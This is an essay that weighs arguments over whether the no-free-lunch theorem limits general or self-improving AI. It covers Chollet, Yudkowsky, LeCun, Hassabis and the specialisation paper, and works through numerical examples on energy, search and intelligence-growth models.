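Chollet asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would ever learn to control its limbs. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed 73% rule, which cannot adapt, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% but learns from new flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, Laplace's estimate falls to about 13% after 1,000 flips and 7.7% after 10,000.

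The two possibilities look the same at first, and only an experiment can tell them apart. Yudkowsky accepts that any general method needs some experience before it can do well on a specific problem, but this doesn't prove that it needs a lot.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because self-play works well and a computer can score every finished game perfectly. In scientific research, a test may take months and still not settle whether an idea is right. AlphaGo Zero's speed is therefore weak evidence of how long an AI would need to become good at research.

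### The parts of the essay that don't need the theorem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also objects to Chollet's essay in *Quickies*, a 2017 blog post. He describes the no-free-lunch theorem as the trivial statement that no method can outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. He finds some valuable criticisms in the essay, but nothing close to the standard that computer scientists expect of an impossibility proof. He thinks Chollet's certainty is as unjustified as the near-certainty of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who holds the opposite view.

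Chollet also argues from history. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that a single human can't design an intelligence in one lifetime, because otherwise it would already have happened "over billions of trials". He is estimating a hit rate, which depends on the conditions, as it did for the bacteria that evolved to use citrate. Very few of those billions of people tried to build an AI, and almost none of them had a computer.

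The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, including that intelligence alone doesn't usually explain why some people have had great influence. But he disagrees with Chollet's claim that progress is roughly linear. He argues that science speeds itself up, for example when physics leads to better computers, which then help physicists. He also thinks simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery. Barak doesn't mention the no-free-lunch theorem, and his disagreement with Chollet doesn't depend on it.

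### Is human intelligence general?

The neuroscientist Blake Richards gave a more careful version of the argument in an interview. He said that no AI can be good at everything, but that "everything" includes bizarre tasks that nobody needs an AI to do. He said there is no proof that an AI can't be good at the tasks people care about.

Richards still doubts that a single system will fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about a visit from your grandmother, because models had transferred well to tasks related to their training but less well to distant ones. He says that Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task, still benefited more from training within a domain than from training across all of them. Newer models can strengthen or weaken this argument because it rests on experiments, but they can't affect the theorem.

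In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun argues that general intelligence would have to be good at all kinds of task, and that humans are bad at many of them. At chess, for example, people don't have enough memory to explore many possible moves. He concludes that human intelligence only seems general to us. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he repeated the point in February 2026, adding route planning and solving equations as examples.

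This argument doesn't need the no-free-lunch theorem, because a few examples are enough to show that people aren't good at everything. What matters is the first premise, and Hassabis rejects it. He says that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that the theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he calls a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He says that human brains and large AI models are approximately general in this sense, since they are approximate Turing machines. (A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation a computer can.)

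Hassabis's definition has two problems. First, a system that can carry out any computation can't necessarily learn any pattern, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Second, "given enough time" is such a weak requirement that even Levin search meets it. So a system could be general in Hassabis's sense and still be useless for any problem people want to solve.

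His better evidence is that humans evolved as hunter-gatherers, yet they invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. Neither the theorem nor the fact that computers beat us at chess conflicts with this.

### The case for specialised AI

LeCun and three other researchers developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They reply to Hassabis that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions.

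That is true, but it is also true of every machine. There are 2^(2^60) pass/fail functions on 60-bit strings. A computer with a trillion bits of memory can be in only 2^(10^12) different states, so it can represent at most that many of the functions. With a million times as much memory, it could still represent fewer than one in 2^(10^17) of them. By this measure, a pocket calculator and the best possible AI are both almost perfectly narrow. The measure gives every function equal weight, but nearly all of them are patternless tables that nobody would want to compute.

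The paper then makes three arguments against aiming for a single general system.

| Premises | Conclusion | Use of the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| No method is best on every problem, and energy is finite | An AI that is good at every computable task isn't feasible | Supports the first premise |
| Methods do well by fitting their target problems, and unrelated tasks compete for capacity | A specialist will usually beat a generalist | Supports the first premise |
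| Planning is intractable in the worst case | Broad generality need not be cheap | None |

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each task approaches zero. They present this as another way of stating the theorem. But the theorem would hold even if computation used no energy, and when performance is averaged over all possible problems, as in the theorem, specialists do no better than generalists.

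The energy argument depends on two assumptions of its own. The first is that the system divides its energy evenly among tasks. It could instead spend half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, and so on, which would leave plenty for the tasks that matter. The second is that learning one task doesn't help with the rest. Suppose each of 100 tasks takes ten units of energy to learn, but nine of those units go on skills that all the tasks share, such as reading. Training 100 separate specialists takes 1,000 units, while training one system on everything takes 9 + 100 = 109, because it learns the shared skills only once. Someone who needs only one task would still use the least energy by training a single specialist, which takes ten units.

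The second argument is stronger because it compares systems with the same resources. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* similarly concludes that for any problem a general system solves, we can probably use the same resources to build something that solves it better. The post also notes that this argument doesn't establish how much better.

A combination of 1,024 predictors loses at most ten bits compared with the best of them, so it needs hardly any extra data. But running all of them takes 1,024 times as much computing as running one, unless something chooses which ones to run.

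Some large AI models do make such a choice by sending each input to a few specialised parts of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues count these models as evidence for specialisation. They predict that an AI trained to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at protein folding "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because a single system that did both jobs very well could count as confirming it. It also means the argument doesn't rule out one system for many tasks.

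Their evidence includes AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures much better than earlier methods, and cases in which training on several tasks made a model worse at some of them. AlphaFold shows that a specialist can do extremely well. To show that specialisation was the reason it did well, someone would have to compare it with a broader system trained on the same protein data with similar computing power.

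The third argument doesn't use the no-free-lunch theorem. It relies on a worst-case result, which doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that planning is often possible in practice.

They propose a different goal for the field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new tasks. The goal is so broad that an AI that reached it would be general in the ordinary sense of the word. The theorem doesn't rule out such an AI, because the goal covers only useful tasks. But the paper leaves "useful" undefined, so it doesn't specify which problems the AI has to fit.

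### Two meanings of the worst case

Commenters on the forum post *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* also disagree about what the theorem implies for AI that must work under the worst possible conditions. One writes that machine learning usually can't solve problems under worst-case assumptions because of the theorem. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple replies that such problems are too easy, since brute-force search already achieves the best possible worst case, and that researchers have to consider average cases to make progress.

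Both are right about the hidden string with pass/fail scoring. An adversary can force any method to try every string, so all methods that never repeat a string share the best possible worst case. But if the budget is 1,000 evaluations, none of these "optimal" methods is good enough. Another reply makes this objection, and Dalrymple agrees with it. Finding the method with the best worst case is usually easier than finding the one with the best average. Finding a method whose worst case is acceptable is harder, and typically impossible in machine learning.

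A further comment suggests the more achievable goal of guaranteeing that a method never does much worse than the best of a given set. The combined predictor provides this guarantee.

### AI that improves its own methods

An AI that redesigns itself is searching for a better search method, so the no-free-lunch theorem about learning from past problems applies. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the redesigns that worked best so far are no more likely than the others to help with the next problem.

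Self-improvement can still work if the problems have something in common. Suppose an AI has to find a series of hidden 20-bit strings with pass/fail scoring, and all the strings start with the same ten bits. Blind search needs 524,288.5 evaluations per string on average. The AI could instead test 1,024 search methods on the first string, each of which assumes a different first ten bits and tries all 1,024 possible endings. This takes at most 1,048,576 evaluations. The AI then keeps the method that worked, and each later string takes only 512.5 evaluations on average. If the first ten bits changed at random from one string to the next, the improved method would almost always fail.

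The AI in this example improves only once, because after that it has nothing left to learn about the first ten bits. An intelligence explosion would need many improvements in a row, each making the next one easier to find. Whether that happens depends on how quickly further improvements become more difficult.

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, quotes a calculation by the technologist Ramez Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence N is N², an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. This new mind would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

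But by the same calculation, the team could have designed a mind only as intelligent as itself, and could never have built the first AI. We can correct for this by assuming that a team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, and that a designer twice as intelligent can handle twice the difficulty in the same time. The table shows the results.

| Difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence N | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Fourth AI | Limit |
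|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

After the same first success, intelligence can double in every generation or level off almost immediately. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour any of these rows. The model is also very crude, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, and a later AI might have more computing power or run many copies of itself at once.

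Bottlenecks can also limit how fast AI research goes. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up the brains of AI researchers by a factor of 1,000 and guesses that progress might be only 50 times as fast, because their experiments would still take time. His guess implies that about 1.9% of the original research time is spent on things that don't speed up. If it were 20%, progress would be only about five times as fast. Researchers can gather evidence on this by measuring how much of their time they spend waiting for experiments.

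### When the theorem doesn't apply but the problem is still hard

The opposite mistake is to assume that an AI can do anything the theorem doesn't rule out. The forum post *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* describes a hypothetical AI that produces brilliant scientific papers every few minutes, thinks 1,000 times faster than people and copies itself at will. The post is right that the theorem allows all of this. But the theorem also allows many things that nobody knows how to build, so that alone is no reason to expect such an AI.

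AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* similarly goes beyond its evidence. It argues that the theorems haven't stopped humans from using the universe's structure in research, and won't stop artificial systems from doing so "much more effectively". Human success shows that the theorems allow at least human-level research, but it doesn't show how much more effective an AI could be, which may vary by task.

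*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes the theorems as uninteresting, because an AI only has to do well in most environments. But it also raises the possibility that some stronger limit might make it very hard for intelligence to generalise. Nobody has proved such a limit, but the failure of the argument from no free lunch doesn't rule one out.

Arbital notes that some general impossibility results do apply to the real world. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, rules out perpetual motion machines however intelligent their designer is. Other results apply to a general problem that an AI may not need to solve. Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary protein is NP-hard in theory, but living things mostly use proteins that fold reliably, and an AI that designs proteins can do the same.

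That option isn't available when someone else chooses the problem in order to make it hard. If a password is a random string and only its hash is known, an AI that works 1,000 times faster can make 1,000 times as many guesses, but adding ten random bits to the password cancels the advantage.
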